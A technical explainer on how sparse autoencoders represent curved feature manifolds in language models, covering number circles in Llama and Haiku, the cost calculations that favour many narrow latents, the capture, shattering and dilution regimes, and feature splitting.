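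For 36 + 59, the attribution graph has two paths. On the approximate path, a latent for adding something near 57 activates a latent for "near 36 plus near 60", which activates a latent for sums near 92. On the exact path, latents for the final digits 6 and 9 lead to a latent for sums that end in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The approximate path can be off by up to about five without changing the answer, so broad tuning is good enough there.

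The same latents are also active outside arithmetic prompts, including on dates. The one for 6 and 9 is active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, Haiku predicts that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. Two groups of latents represent the journal's founding year. One responds to journals founded around 1960, and the other to journals founded in a year ending in 0. Together they split the year into an approximate date and a final digit, much as in Llama, even though the model and the type of dictionary are different.

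Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the latent for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, and the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The new last digit is correct, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, and the decade stayed the same. An attribution graph is only a hypothesis about the model, and the researchers say their graphs give satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. The intervention is stronger evidence that the digit code has a role of its own, because it changes Haiku's own output.

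### Numbers on several circles

Research on how models store numbers suggests where these two codes come from. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a generalised helix, and that this shape plays a strong causal role in addition and subtraction. Such a curve winds around several circles at once. For a number n and a circle with period T, the position on the circle is

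(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* gives the example of 17, which is at position 1 on a circle of period 2, position 2 on one of period 5, position 7 on one of period 10, and position 17 on one of period 100. The circle of period 100 alone would distinguish every number below 100. Goodfire considers it an open question why the model also has the smaller circles, but suspects that the largest is too imprecise. The numbers 16 and 17 are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 36° on the circle of period 10 and 180° on the circle of period 2.

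An autoencoder that covered these circles with ordinary latents would end up with both kinds of tuning. Take a latent whose encoder direction points at position 7 on the circle of period 10. Before the threshold, its value is proportional to

cos(2π(n − 7)/10)

The cosine is 1 when n ends in 7, about 0.81 when n ends in 6 or 8, and at most 0.31 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.9, the latent fires only on numbers that end in 7. If the latent instead points at a position on the circle of period 100, with the same threshold, the cosine stays above 0.9 for seven steps in each direction, so the latent fires on 15 consecutive numbers. The digit latents and the decade latents could therefore both be tuned to short arcs, but on different circles. Bhalla and colleagues did not test whether Llama's years have this structure, but it is consistent with their description of the year manifold as a helix.

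The network itself contains neurons with periodic tuning. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identified 28 MLP neurons at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of that layer's total, that compute sums. The neurons fall into separate groups by period, and each group writes to the circle with the matching period. The paper reliably recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These neurons show that tuning to final digits can exist without an autoencoder. It can also exist without a digit token to detect, since the sums in these prompts are not yet written out. Because these are neurons rather than latents, they don't show what a dictionary would learn at that layer.

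Llama also uses these neurons for months, weekdays and hours. Asked which month is six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February, rather than rotating a circle of twelve months. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from a month question into an unrelated addition prompt, Llama output the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It never output a month. They also changed the answers to month questions by moving the activation around the base-10 circles, but this required enlarging the circles to ten times their natural size. The circles are therefore probably not the whole mechanism.

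This is consistent with the month and weekday circles of Engels and colleagues, who intervened on the token that names the day or month. Feucht and colleagues also find a circle at that token, across layers. At the final token, where Llama computes the answer, the circle for the resulting month or day appears reliably only at layers 22–25, several layers after the sum is computed. So the variable that latents have to represent changes within a single question. A dictionary trained on layer 8 might have latents for August at the word "August", while one trained on layer 18 might represent the same question's answer at the final token with latents for numbers near 14 and numbers ending in 4.

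## Why does sparsity favour many narrow latents?

Four latents are enough to reconstruct a flat circle exactly, yet autoencoders often use many more, mainly because sparsity penalties favour reconstructing each point with one latent instead of two. When two latents with different directions fire together, their activations add up to more than the length of the vector they produce, just as two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. A single latent pointing in the direction of that vector would produce it with a lower L1 penalty. It would also halve the number of active latents, which an L0 penalty counts. As a dictionary grows, more points on the circle have a latent pointing almost straight at them, and each latent needs to fire only on a short arc.

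### The cost of a circle

Take a unit circle on which every angle is equally common, and place n decoder directions of length one around it at even intervals of δ = 2π/n. Suppose that the two nearest latents reconstruct each point exactly. For a point at an angle φ past one direction, and so δ − φ short of the next, their activations must be

z₁ = sin(δ − φ)/sin δ and z₂ = sin φ/sin δ

The L1 cost is their sum, which simplifies to

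z₁ + z₂ = cos(φ − δ/2)/cos(δ/2)

The cost is 1 for a point that lies on a direction and rises to 1/cos(π/n) halfway between two. Integrating over φ from 0 to δ gives 2 tan(δ/2), and dividing by δ gives the average:

mean L1 cost = tan(π/n)/(π/n)

Now allow only one active latent per point. The best one is the nearest, at an angle ψ of at most π/n. Its best activation is cos ψ, which leaves a squared error of sin²ψ. Averaging over ψ from −π/n to π/n gives

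mean squared error = 1/2 − sin(2π/n)/(4π/n)

| Latents (n) | Spacing | Mean L1 cost, exact reconstruction | Mean squared error, one active latent | π²/(3n²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 90° | 1.273 | 0.182 | 0.206 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.055 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

With unlimited latents, the L1 penalty would fall to 1 and the squared error to 0. Expanding both formulas for small π/n shows that each quantity is about π²/(3n²) above its limit. Doubling the number of latents therefore closes about three quarters of the remaining gap.

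These gains are small compared with the gain from representing the circle at all. With λ = 0.1, the full loss is 1 with no latents and about 0.122 with four latents that have the best possible activations. No number of latents can bring it below 0.0975, so the first four provide 97% of the possible reduction.

An L0 penalty instead adds λ to the loss for each active latent. Exact reconstruction takes two latents at almost every point, however large the dictionary is, so extra latents help only by bringing more points close enough to a direction for one latent to be enough. At an angle ψ from a direction, dropping the second latent reduces the penalty by λ and adds an error of sin²ψ. With λ = 0.1, this lowers the loss within about 18° of a direction. Ten latents bring every point that close, and after that only the reconstruction error can fall, again as 1/n². A TopK autoencoder has no penalty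 to reduce. If it can use two latents for the circle at each point, three directions already allow exact reconstruction, and adding more latents brings no further improvement.

### Surfaces with more dimensions

The n directions are the corners of a polygon inside the circle, and the L1 cost depends on how far the circle bulges out beyond the polygon's edges. Hoehner (2025), in *From Circles to Convex Bodies*, surveys how well flat-sided shapes approximate curved ones, and traces the rate to two facts. A smooth surface departs from a flat piece by an amount proportional to the square of the piece's width. If n pieces cover a surface of intrinsic dimension D, each has a width of about n^(−1/D). The gap therefore shrinks as

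(n^(−1/D))² = n^(−2/D)

which is 1/n² for a circle and 1/n for an ordinary sphere.

For codes with one active latent, the matching result is Zador's theorem, which is about approximating a distribution with n points. Aydin (2025) explains in *Asymptotics of the quantization problem on metric measure spaces* that the typical distance to the nearest point falls as n^(−1/D), so the squared distance falls as n^(−2/D). Here too, D is the intrinsic dimension, even if the manifold winds through many more dimensions. Placing the points off the manifold does not change the rate. A latent can adjust its strength while a fixed point cannot, but this does not change the rate either when all the activations have the same length.

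Haiku's twisting character-count curve has intrinsic dimension one, so its remaining gain should also shrink as 1/n². The constant is larger for a longer curve, so a twisting curve needs more latents than a circle of the same radius to reach the same accuracy. By Zador's theorem, the density of points that minimises squared error on a curve follows the cube root of the data's density, so points should be twice as close together where the data is eight times as dense. This might be one reason Haiku's later latents cover more characters, since fewer lines reach the higher counts.

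The number of latents an SAE can use on a manifold rises steeply with the manifold's dimension, D. Capturing 90% of the remaining gain takes about three times as many latents when D = 1, ten times as many when D = 2 and 1,000 times as many when D = 6. The possible gain is also larger for a high-dimensional sphere. With one positive and one negative latent per axis, the mean L1 penalty is 1.273 for a circle but 2.19 for a unit sphere in seven dimensions, and the minimum is 1 for both.

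### What a ReLU encoder can compute

All of this assumes ideal codes, in which every point gets the best activations for the given directions. A trained autoencoder has to compute its activations with an encoder, and an ordinary ReLU encoder often can't produce the ideal ones. Bhalla and colleagues attach the same caveat to their theorem about capturing manifolds, and call the difference between the ideal and computed activations the amortization gap.

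The circle shows where the gap comes from. In the exact code, a latent's activation at an angle φ from its own direction is

sin(δ − |φ|)/sin δ

as far as the neighbouring directions, and zero beyond them. For four latents this is just cos φ, which a ReLU latent with no bias computes exactly. For more than four, the curve has a sharp peak, whereas a ReLU latent's tuning curve on a circle is the top of a cosine wave and has a rounded one.

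Narrow latents with rounded activation curves make the reconstruction too long between their directions. Suppose the latents are closely spaced and each fires as far as its neighbours' directions. Halfway between two directions, each of the two latents should be at half its peak, but a rounded curve is still at three quarters, so the reconstruction is about 1.5 times as long there as at the directions themselves. If each latent instead fires across three spacings on either side, so that about six are active at once, the length varies by only about 4%. A ReLU encoder may therefore need wider latents than the ideal code. The extra overlap adds little to an L1 penalty, which depends on the total activation, but an L0 penalty increases with every active latent.

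### Circles, spheres and shells

Michaud and colleagues tested how trained autoencoders behave on single manifolds, starting with ReLU autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. In the dictionaries they show, with 4, 8 and 24 latents, each latent fires on a shorter arc as the number of latents grows. The loss falls slightly as latents are added, and it can take dozens of them to level off. This roughly matches the calculation, in which the ideal L1 penalty with 24 latents is already within 0.6% of its minimum.

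They then measured the per-feature loss curve, L(n), for hollow unit hyperspheres of various dimensions, where every point is at distance 1 from zero. L(n) is the lowest loss an autoencoder reaches on one feature with n latents. Each training run had 12,000 steps of 2,048 points, with λ = 0.1. For the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss kept falling as the number of latents grew to at least 10,000.

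However, the loss improved very slowly. For spheres of dimension 6 to 8, it fell roughly as n^(−0.05) between 100 and 10,000 latents, so a hundredfold increase in latents reduced it by only about a fifth. This is compatible with the −2/D rule, which would give an exponent of about −0.3, because the rule covers only the part of the loss that extra latents can remove. The measured loss also includes the L1 penalty that remains with any number of latents, which flattens the curve. Imperfect encoders or incomplete training may flatten it further.

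The result changed when Michaud and colleagues also varied the points' distance from zero between 0.5 and 2, which turns each sphere into a thick shell. The loss then stopped improving once there were about twice as many latents as embedding dimensions, or 16 latents in eight dimensions. This probably corresponds to one positive and one negative latent for each axis. They consider shells more realistic than hollow spheres because a feature's intensity usually varies.

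JumpReLU autoencoders gave the same contrast between spheres and shells. Their sparsity penalty was a tanh function of the activations, which at the chosen setting is almost linear for activations up to 2, so it acted much like an L1 penalty. Neither set of experiments shows what a penalty that counts active latents would do.

The objective alone can't explain the plateau on shells. With exact ideal codes, doubling a point's magnitude doubles all its activations, so narrow latents reduce the L1 penalty by the same proportion at every distance from zero. The plateau must come from what the encoder can compute or which solutions training finds.

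### Why varying magnitude gets in the way

A likely cause is the encoder's threshold. Consider a ReLU latent with an encoder direction of length one and a bias of −τ. For a point at distance r from zero and at an angle ψ from that direction, the latent fires when

r cos ψ > τ

On a hollow circle, r is always 1, and τ = 0.97 limits the latent to about 15° on either side. On a shell, the same latent never fires at distances below 0.97, but at distance 2 it fires up to 61° away. Lowering τ to 0.48 lets it fire up to 15° away at distance 0.5, but also up to 61° away at distance 1 and 76° at distance 2. With 24 such latents around the circle, about two would fire on points at distance 0.5 and ten on points at distance 2. Between those distances, r would grow fourfold, but the latent's peak activation, r − τ, would grow about 89-fold.

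A latent fires over the same range of angles at every magnitude only when τ = 0, and it then fires up to 90° away on either side. A basis needs latents this broad. Four of them can reconstruct every point of a flat circle at any magnitude, and 2d are enough in d dimensions, which matches the observed plateau. A direct test would train dictionaries on shells using ideal codes computed for each point, without a ReLU encoder. If the threshold is what prevents narrow latents, they should reappear.

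A JumpReLU latent's activation can be r cos ψ, with no threshold subtracted, so it grows in proportion to the magnitude r. But the latent is active only when r cos ψ exceeds the threshold, so the range of angles it covers still changes with r. Since JumpReLU autoencoders plateau too, this changing range is probably the main obstacle.

A theorem about ReLU latents supports the same explanation. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single latent can fire on one set of points and no others only if the set's convex hull (the smallest shape without dents that contains it) does not touch the convex hull of the remaining points. An arc of a hollow circle meets this condition, apart from its end points, but a slice of a shell that covers the same angles at all magnitudes does not, because the hull of the remaining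 points overlaps it.

Two latents can pick out the slice together if both boundaries pass through zero and the slice is where both latents fire. Each latent is then broad, and only their overlap is narrow. Requiring more latents to fire at once lets their shared region match a smooth convex shape more closely. Zhang and colleagues also find an exponent like that of the −2/D rule for this kind of combination.

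### TopK selection and cones

Michaud and colleagues did not test TopK autoencoders, which may behave differently. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares the receptive fields that different encoders allow. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, which suits concepts that such a boundary can separate. A TopK latent fires where its score is among the k highest, which produces pyramid-shaped regions that separate concepts by angle.

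Ignoring biases, doubling an activation's length doubles every latent's score and leaves their ranking unchanged, so TopK would select the same latents, each with twice the activation. A narrow latent could therefore cover the same range of directions at every magnitude in a shell. The wedge-shaped regions that Bhalla and colleagues found for weekdays in TopK autoencoders are consistent with this. BatchTopK ranks activations across a batch, so weak inputs compete with strong ones and a latent's range can again depend on magnitude.

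Hindupur and colleagues also point out that TopK uses the same k for every input, so it can't adapt to concepts that need different numbers of latents. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders can. An autoencoder's activation function therefore affects both whether narrow latents would lower the loss and whether the encoder can produce them.

Manifolds that do not surround zero are another exception. The weekday circle is probably one of them, since the separate intensity component that Engels and colleagues found suggests a circle lifted away from zero, which forms a cone as its strength r varies. If q is the perpendicular direction that lifts it and h is the height, the feature's contribution is

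r (cos θ · u + sin θ · v + h q)

Now take a latent with no bias and the encoder direction

cos θ₀ · u + sin θ₀ · v − (τ/h) q

Before the ReLU, the latent's value is r (cos(θ − θ₀) − τ). Because the strength r multiplies the whole expression, the latent fires on the same arc at every strength, and its activation grows in proportion to r. The third dimension sets the threshold, as the bias did on the hollow circle. Varying strength therefore need not prevent narrow ReLU latents on a cone, as it does on shells around zero. If real feature manifolds are mostly cones, the plateau that Michaud and colleagues found is weaker evidence about real dictionaries than it first appears.

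### Optimal dictionaries for any data

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) covers dictionaries that minimise the squared error plus an L1 penalty, written as 2λ times the sum of the activations. Activations can't be negative, and decoder directions have length one. The theory makes no assumption about how the data arose, whereas much of the theoretical work on dictionary learning assumes that the data are sparse sums of some true directions and studies when training recovers them. There is no encoder, so the results describe ideal codes.

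With enough latents, there is always an optimal solution in which at most one latent is active for each data point. If a point activates two latents with different directions, then by the triangle inequality, replacing them with one new latent aimed at that point lowers the loss. Points on the same ray from the decoder's offset can share a latent, and points within λ of the offset need none. The smallest optimal dictionary therefore has one latent for each ray that contains any of the remaining points. When λ is small, the best offset is close to the geometric median, the point with the lowest total distance to the data.

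The shape of the data determines how far splitting can go. A straight line has at most two rays, so it needs at most two latents, with opposite directions. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points forming a cross in two dimensions, which has four rays, and only four latents were ever active. The seven days of the week, each varying in strength, lie on seven rays, so they need at most seven latents. A continuous circle has infinitely many rays, so its latents can keep splitting indefinitely.

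Dorrell also derives a test for when splitting stops. One more latent can't reduce the loss if no point has a reconstruction error longer than λ. For the evenly spaced directions on the circle, the best code leaves an error of length

λ/cos(π/n)

wherever two latents are active. This is 1.41λ with four latents and 1.009λ with 24. It is above λ for every finite n, so another latent would always help, though by less and less.

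Real dictionaries are far from the wide limit. A ray describes a whole activation, so in the limit each latent would represent one particular mixture of date, language and topic, much like the structureless dictionary that Gao and colleagues warned about. Dorrell's proof that every local optimum is global needs N(N + 1)/2 latents for N data points, or 500,500 latents for 1,000 points. The result shows that the objective always favours finer latents on a curved manifold, but an actual dictionary also has to divide its latents among many features.

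For dictionaries of ordinary size, Dorrell derives a condition that the latents of any locally optimal dictionary must satisfy, which relates the angles between their directions to how they fire together. If one latent fires only when another is active, the pair fails the condition unless both point in the same direction. Neighbouring fragments of a circle pass the pairwise version, because each fires at some points where the other doesn't, and neither fires on the rest of the circle. An optimal dictionary can therefore contain fragments but not a broader latent that is active whenever one of them is, such as a general "weekday" latent that fires whenever a Tuesday latent does. This may be why dictionaries often lack a latent for the manifold as a whole.

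Trained autoencoders appear to satisfy the condition, at least among common latents. Dorrell checked a GPT-2 small autoencoder with 24,576 latents and found no violations among 14 million pairs in which each latent was active on more than 0.5% of tokens. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2% gave 77 million pairs and still no violations. This suggests ideal codes are a reasonable guide to real dictionaries, but the test is easy to pass. A pair can satisfy the condition if the narrower latent fires without the broader one on just a single token. The cut-off also excludes most of the dictionary, probably including nearly all fragments of a variable as rare as the year.

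## When do latents tile a manifold and when do they span it?

Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on one manifold at a time. Real activations mix several manifolds, so a dictionary has to divide its latents among them. Bhalla and colleagues studied how autoencoders represent individual manifolds in such a mixture. They proved a theorem about when a small group of latents represents a whole manifold, then tested trained autoencoders on synthetic mixtures and on Llama 3.1 8B.

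### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the manifold's subspace and represents every point on it. The other two regimes, shattering and dilution, are forms of tiling. In shattering, each latent responds to its own patch of the manifold, and one or very few fire at any point. In dilution, several partly redundant latents fire at each point, and no small group can represent the whole manifold.

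| Regime | Latents serving the manifold | Receptive field of each | Which latents fire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capture | about as many as the embedding dimension | the whole manifold | the same group everywhere |
| Shattering | many, and more for a larger manifold | a small patch | one or very few, different in each patch |
| Dilution | many, often ten times the embedding dimension | patches that overlap heavily | several, changing gradually along the manifold |

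Two perpendicular latents would capture a flat circle if their activations could be negative. Twenty-four latents that each fire on a separate 15° arc would shatter it. If each of the 24 fired on a 90° arc instead, six would be active at every point and they would dilute the circle. All three codes can reconstruct the circle well, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show which regime applies.

The formal definition of capture uses a fixed group of latents S. With zᵢ(x) for a latent's activation at the point x and dᵢ for its decoder direction, S captures the manifold at precision ε if

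‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε

at every point, where the sum runs only over the latents in S. Other latents may also fire, but the reconstruction has to be good without them.

### The subspace-recovery theorem

Suppose that a manifold lies in a flat subspace of k dimensions, after subtracting any constant offset. The theorem guarantees capture under three conditions:

- The dictionary contains k latents whose directions span exactly this subspace.
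- The dictionary's coherence μ is below 1/(2k − 1).
- The autoencoder reconstructs every point on the manifold with an error of at most ε.

The k latents then capture the manifold to within an error proportional to ε. The error bound has 1 − (2k − 1)μ in its denominator, so it weakens as the coherence μ approaches 1/(2k − 1).

Coherence measures how similar the two most similar latents are. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, write it as

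μ = max |dᵢ · dⱼ|

over all pairs of different latents, with every direction scaled to length one. It is 0 if all directions are perpendicular and 1 if any two coincide or point in opposite directions.

The limit of 1/(2k − 1) comes from orthogonal matching pursuit, the procedure that stands in for the encoder in the theorem. It picks the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts the best fit, and repeats with the remainder. Take a point that is a sum of the k right latents, the largest with a coefficient of size a. The match with that latent is at least a − (k − 1)μa, because each of the others can cancel at most μa of it. The match with any latent outside the group is at most kμa. The procedure is therefore certain to choose a latent from the group if

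1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ

which rearranges to μ < 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, the limit is 1/3, so the lines along any two directions in the dictionary must be more than 70.5° apart. For a manifold with an embedding dimension of six, like Haiku's character-count curve, they must be more than 84.8° apart.

### What the theorem leaves out

The first condition assumes much of what needs to be shown, because it requires the dictionary to already contain the right group. The second rules out most tiling by assumption. Any k + 1 directions whose similarities are all below 1/k are linearly independent, so they cannot fit into k dimensions. The limit of 1/(2k − 1) is at least as strict, so the manifold's subspace has room for at most k latents. A dictionary with 24 latents around a circle fails the condition because neighbours are only 15° apart. The theorem shows that a dictionary with exactly the right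 latents, and no others in the same subspace, will use them. It doesn't show that training produces such a dictionary, and both the L1 calculation for the circle and Dorrell's results give reasons to expect finer dictionaries.

Coherence also depends on the most similar pair of latents in the whole dictionary, including latents unrelated to the manifold. Among 512 random directions in 128 dimensions, the most similar pair typically has a similarity of about 0.4, which is already too high for a circle. The usual training loss doesn't directly penalize similar directions.

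A further problem is that matching pursuit normally allows negative coefficients, while ReLU and TopK encoders do not. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, point out that a group of latents without negative coefficients can reach only a cone within its subspace. For example, two perpendicular latents cover only a quarter of a circle centered at zero. Covering the whole circle with latents in its plane takes at least three, one more than the coherence condition allows.

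This obstacle depends on where the manifold sits relative to zero. If a circle is lifted away from zero by at least 1.41 times its radius, it fits inside the cone of three perpendicular latents, so their non-negative activations can reproduce every point on it. The weekday circle is probably lifted, but its height relative to its radius is unclear. Ordinary latents can therefore capture some manifolds, but manifolds centred on zero are the most difficult.

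Even if a good sparse code exists, the amortization gap may keep the encoder from finding it. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) consider signals with N entries, at most K of them non-zero, compressed into fewer than N dimensions. Under conditions that let an ideal sparse method recover these signals, they prove that an ordinary encoder cannot recover all of them if K is 2 or more. This is because the encoder computes only linear functions of the compressed input before its nonlinearity, so those values span no more dimensions than the input does. The proof concerns all possible sparse signals, so it doesn't establish how large the gap is for a particular manifold.

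### Forty-eight manifolds in 128 dimensions

To see what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark from eight types of manifold, with six versions of each. Line segments have an embedding dimension of one, and circles and flat discs have two. Spheres, helices, Möbius strips and Swiss rolls (sheets rolled into a spiral) have three, and tori have four. The researchers centred each manifold on zero, scaled it to the same average size, and placed it in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each sample is the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise.

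They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on two million samples, with budgets from 3 to 25 active latents. Their main measure of capture, restricted R², tests whether a few latents can reproduce one manifold's contribution to the mixture:

1. Run the autoencoder on a million new samples.
2. Choose a manifold and keep only the samples in which it is active.
3. Find the decoder direction that explains the most variance in the manifold's true contributions, remove the part it explains, and repeat until there are n latents.
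4. Set the activations of all other latents to zero and decode.
5. Compare the result with the true contributions.

If m is a true contribution, m̂ its restricted reconstruction and m̄ the average true contribution, the score is

R² = 1 − Σ‖m − m̂‖² / Σ‖m − m̄‖²

A score near 1 when n equals the embedding dimension indicates capture. The choice in step 3 uses only the decoder directions, while step 4 uses the encoder's activations on mixed samples. A low score can therefore mean either that the right latents are missing or that the encoder activates them badly. Keeping the trained decoder but replacing the encoder with a fresh optimisation for each input, as O'Neill and colleagues describe, would help distinguish the two.

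The score is also hard on non-negative latents. Consider three codes for a unit circle, each restricted to two latents:

| Code | Restricted R² at n = 2 |
| --- | --- |
| Two perpendicular latents, negative activations allowed | 1.00 |
| Four latents along u, −u, v and −v, no negative activations | 0.50 |
| Eight evenly spaced latents, only the nearest active | 0.24 |

The second code is compact and exact, but it receives only half the full score because the selection picks u and v, whose activations cover only the positive halves of the two axes. Raising n to four may not help, because removing the variance along u and v leaves none for −u and −v to explain. Choosing latents by how much their activations reduce the error would avoid this problem.

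Two other measures describe the receptive fields. Support size is the number of latents that fire on at least 10% of the samples in which a manifold is active. Each other manifold is present in only 3/47 (about 6%) of those samples, so the cut-off excludes latents that serve other manifolds. It also excludes narrow fragments. The dictionary has about 11 latents per manifold, and if 11 latents divided a manifold evenly without overlap, each would fire on about 9% of it and none would count towards support size.

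Receptive field spread is the average distance between the points where a latent fires, divided by the average distance between points on the whole manifold. It is near 0 for a latent that fires only in a tight cluster and 1 for one that fires everywhere. A non-negative latent that fires on half a circle has a spread of about 0.73, so even the latents in the compact four-latent code have a spread below 1.

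### The best sparsity budget

As the budget grows, the autoencoders move through all three regimes, and capture is best at an intermediate budget. Four manifolds are active at once, but a budget of four is below the optimum because it leaves only one latent per manifold at each point, which is enough to span a segment but nothing else. The average embedding dimension in the benchmark is 2.6, so spanning four manifolds takes ten or eleven active latents.

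The results fit this count. At budgets of about 8 to 16, grouping latents by their statistical couplings gives the cleanest groups, one for each manifold. At lower budgets, different manifolds share latents. At the highest budgets, the latents for a single manifold split into several groups. Bhalla and colleagues identify this splitting with dilution.

Fel and colleagues explain the lower end by the number of active latents each kind of representation needs. Representing a point on a manifold faithfully takes as many active latents as the manifold has embedding dimensions, while a single latent aimed at the right neighbourhood gives a rough approximation. The fewer latents the autoencoder can activate, the greater the advantage of the rough approximation. At the upper end, a TopK autoencoder incurs no penalty for activating as many latents as it is allowed, and this dictionary has about four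 times as many latents as the manifolds have embedding dimensions. The autoencoder can probably lower its error a little further by adding redundant latents to manifolds that it could already span.

Goodfire describes dilution as conceptually between shattering and capture, since neighbouring points share some latents but the whole manifold does not share them. In this experiment, however, dilution comes after capture as the budget rises. A diluted dictionary could therefore have too many active latents for its manifolds, and a smaller budget might fix this.

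The theorem cannot explain why capture appears here. It considers one manifold at a time, but four are active here, so k would have to count the latents for all four. For ten or eleven latents, the coherence limit is about 0.05, but any set of 512 directions in 128 dimensions has a coherence of at least 0.077 (the Welch bound). However, coherence guarantees cover the worst case, and sparse recovery often works well even when their conditions aren't met.

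### More manifolds than dimensions

The 48 manifolds have 126 embedding dimensions in total, so they would just fit into the 128-dimensional space without overlapping. They overlap because they are placed randomly, but the superposition is mild. In a later benchmark, Fel and colleagues put 128 manifolds into a 128-dimensional space, with four active at once. Half are segments and the rest are curved or flat shapes of the earlier kinds, for a total of roughly 240 embedding dimensions.

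The TopK autoencoder scored an average R² of about 0.53, even with its best settings and the best-fitting latents for each manifold, as many as the embedding dimension. A least-squares fit given the true subspaces reached 0.99. The average includes the segments, which a single latent can represent, so the score for the other shapes alone is probably lower.

This is stronger evidence against capture than the first benchmark, because this autoencoder can use negative activations, so two perpendicular latents would have been enough for a circle and would have scored close to 1. The encoder's single pass is unlikely to be the main problem either, since Fel and colleagues also trained models that select whole blocks of latents at once, and these scored 0.93 to 0.97 with single-pass encoders. Most of the shortfall seems to come from counting latents one by one.

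### Real activations in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then applied restricted R² to Llama, using the five kinds of autoencoder described earlier. These autoencoders have 8 or 16 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, and most have a sparsity budget of 64, 128 or 256 active latents. They were trained on 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of text. The main analysis includes only the 16 of the 25 listed autoencoders that explain more than 85% of the variance in held-out activations.

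None of the TopK or BatchTopK dictionaries with 65,536 latents passed. With 64 active latents, the larger TopK dictionary explains 84.5% of the variance and the smaller one 85.2%. A larger dictionary should reconstruct better with the same number of active latents, so the larger dictionaries may have needed more training. This makes the experiment weak evidence about how dictionary size affects tiling.

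The manifolds include the years, weekdays, temperatures, ages, colours and sentence lengths described earlier, as well as geographical coordinates, the formality of a sentence and its political bias. Averaged over manifolds and autoencoders, the variance explained keeps rising as latents are added, and levels off only well beyond the manifolds' embedding dimension. PCA describes the same manifolds with a few components. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders are in the dilution regime.

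The late plateau is good evidence that the dictionaries don't reach the ideal of one latent per embedding dimension. It is weaker evidence for dilution, because shattering also takes many latents. The overlap between the latents' tuning curves, such as those for years, favours dilution. Part of the gap from the ideal may come from the measure. Non-negative latents need more than one per dimension to surround zero, and greedy selection can miss those pointing in opposite directions, so even a compact code could plateau late. Greedy selection also isn't guaranteed to find the smallest sufficient group.

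The score is also harder to interpret on real activations, because the contributions aren't known as they are in the synthetic data. The researchers have to estimate the manifold from activations that vary for other reasons too. In the temperature prompts, changing the number changes the last digit as well as the warmth, so a latent for the digit adds to the count even though it isn't a fragment of a temperature curve. The problem is worse for sentence length, because the sentences also differ in subject and wording, among other things. Averaging over manifolds also hides the differences between them. Bhalla and colleagues describe temperature, age and formality as lines, for which one or two latents could be enough, but a single average curve can't show whether any of them came close to capture.

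All the activations come from the last token of a prompt, at one layer of one model. For several of the manifolds, the prompts follow a single template, whereas the autoencoders were trained on ordinary text, where a year or a temperature appears in many contexts and shares the budget with other features. The number of manifolds active on a typical token of real text is also unknown. The synthetic benchmark suggests that the regime depends on how the budget compares with the total number of active dimensions, so without that total it is hard to tell whether 64 active latents is a small budget for Llama.

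Haiku's ten character-count latents, which come from a different model and a crosscoder, look unlike the Llama average. They cover a curve with an embedding dimension of about six. Ten is close to the number needed for capture, since non-negative latents need at least seven directions to reach every part of a six-dimensional space. But usually only two fire at once, so they tile the curve rather than capture it. They don't fit dilution either, since the ten rebuild the average curve well. A restricted R² for the same ten would show how much of the unaveraged variation they account for.

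## How does tiling differ from other feature splitting?

Dictionaries also divide subjects that involve no continuous variable, so finding many latents for one subject does not show that a dictionary has tiled a manifold. Researchers at Anthropic described this division in 2023, after training dictionaries of several sizes on a one-layer language model, and called it feature splitting. The smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and one with 16,384 had many more. In 2024 they found the same pattern in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. A dictionary of 1 million latents had one San Francisco latent, a dictionary of 4 million had two, and a dictionary of 34 million had eleven.

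The Anthropic researchers conjectured in 2023 that a network has an ideal set of very fine features, and that small dictionaries blur similar ones together. On that view, splitting always brings the latents closer to the real features. But at least three other processes (absorption, combinations of features and tiling) also produce groups of related latents. Michaud and colleagues list these as separate reasons why latent frequencies might not match feature frequencies.

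### Real subcategories

The simplest cause of feature splitting is refinement. A single latent for a whole category reconstructs each member with a slight error, so a larger dictionary can lower its loss by giving the main kinds their own latents. Of the three base64 latents, one fires mainly on letters, one mainly on digits, and one on strings that encode ordinary text. The split between letters and digits matters for prediction because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so after a single digit the model can predict that the next character is not a digit.

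Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give a similar example from Gemma 2 2B, where one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". They consider such splits fairly harmless, since both latents are easy to identify. To detect them, they train a probe on the best k latents for a category, add one more, and count a split if the F1 score rises by more than 0.03. (F1 combines false alarms and misses into one score, with a maximum of 1.)

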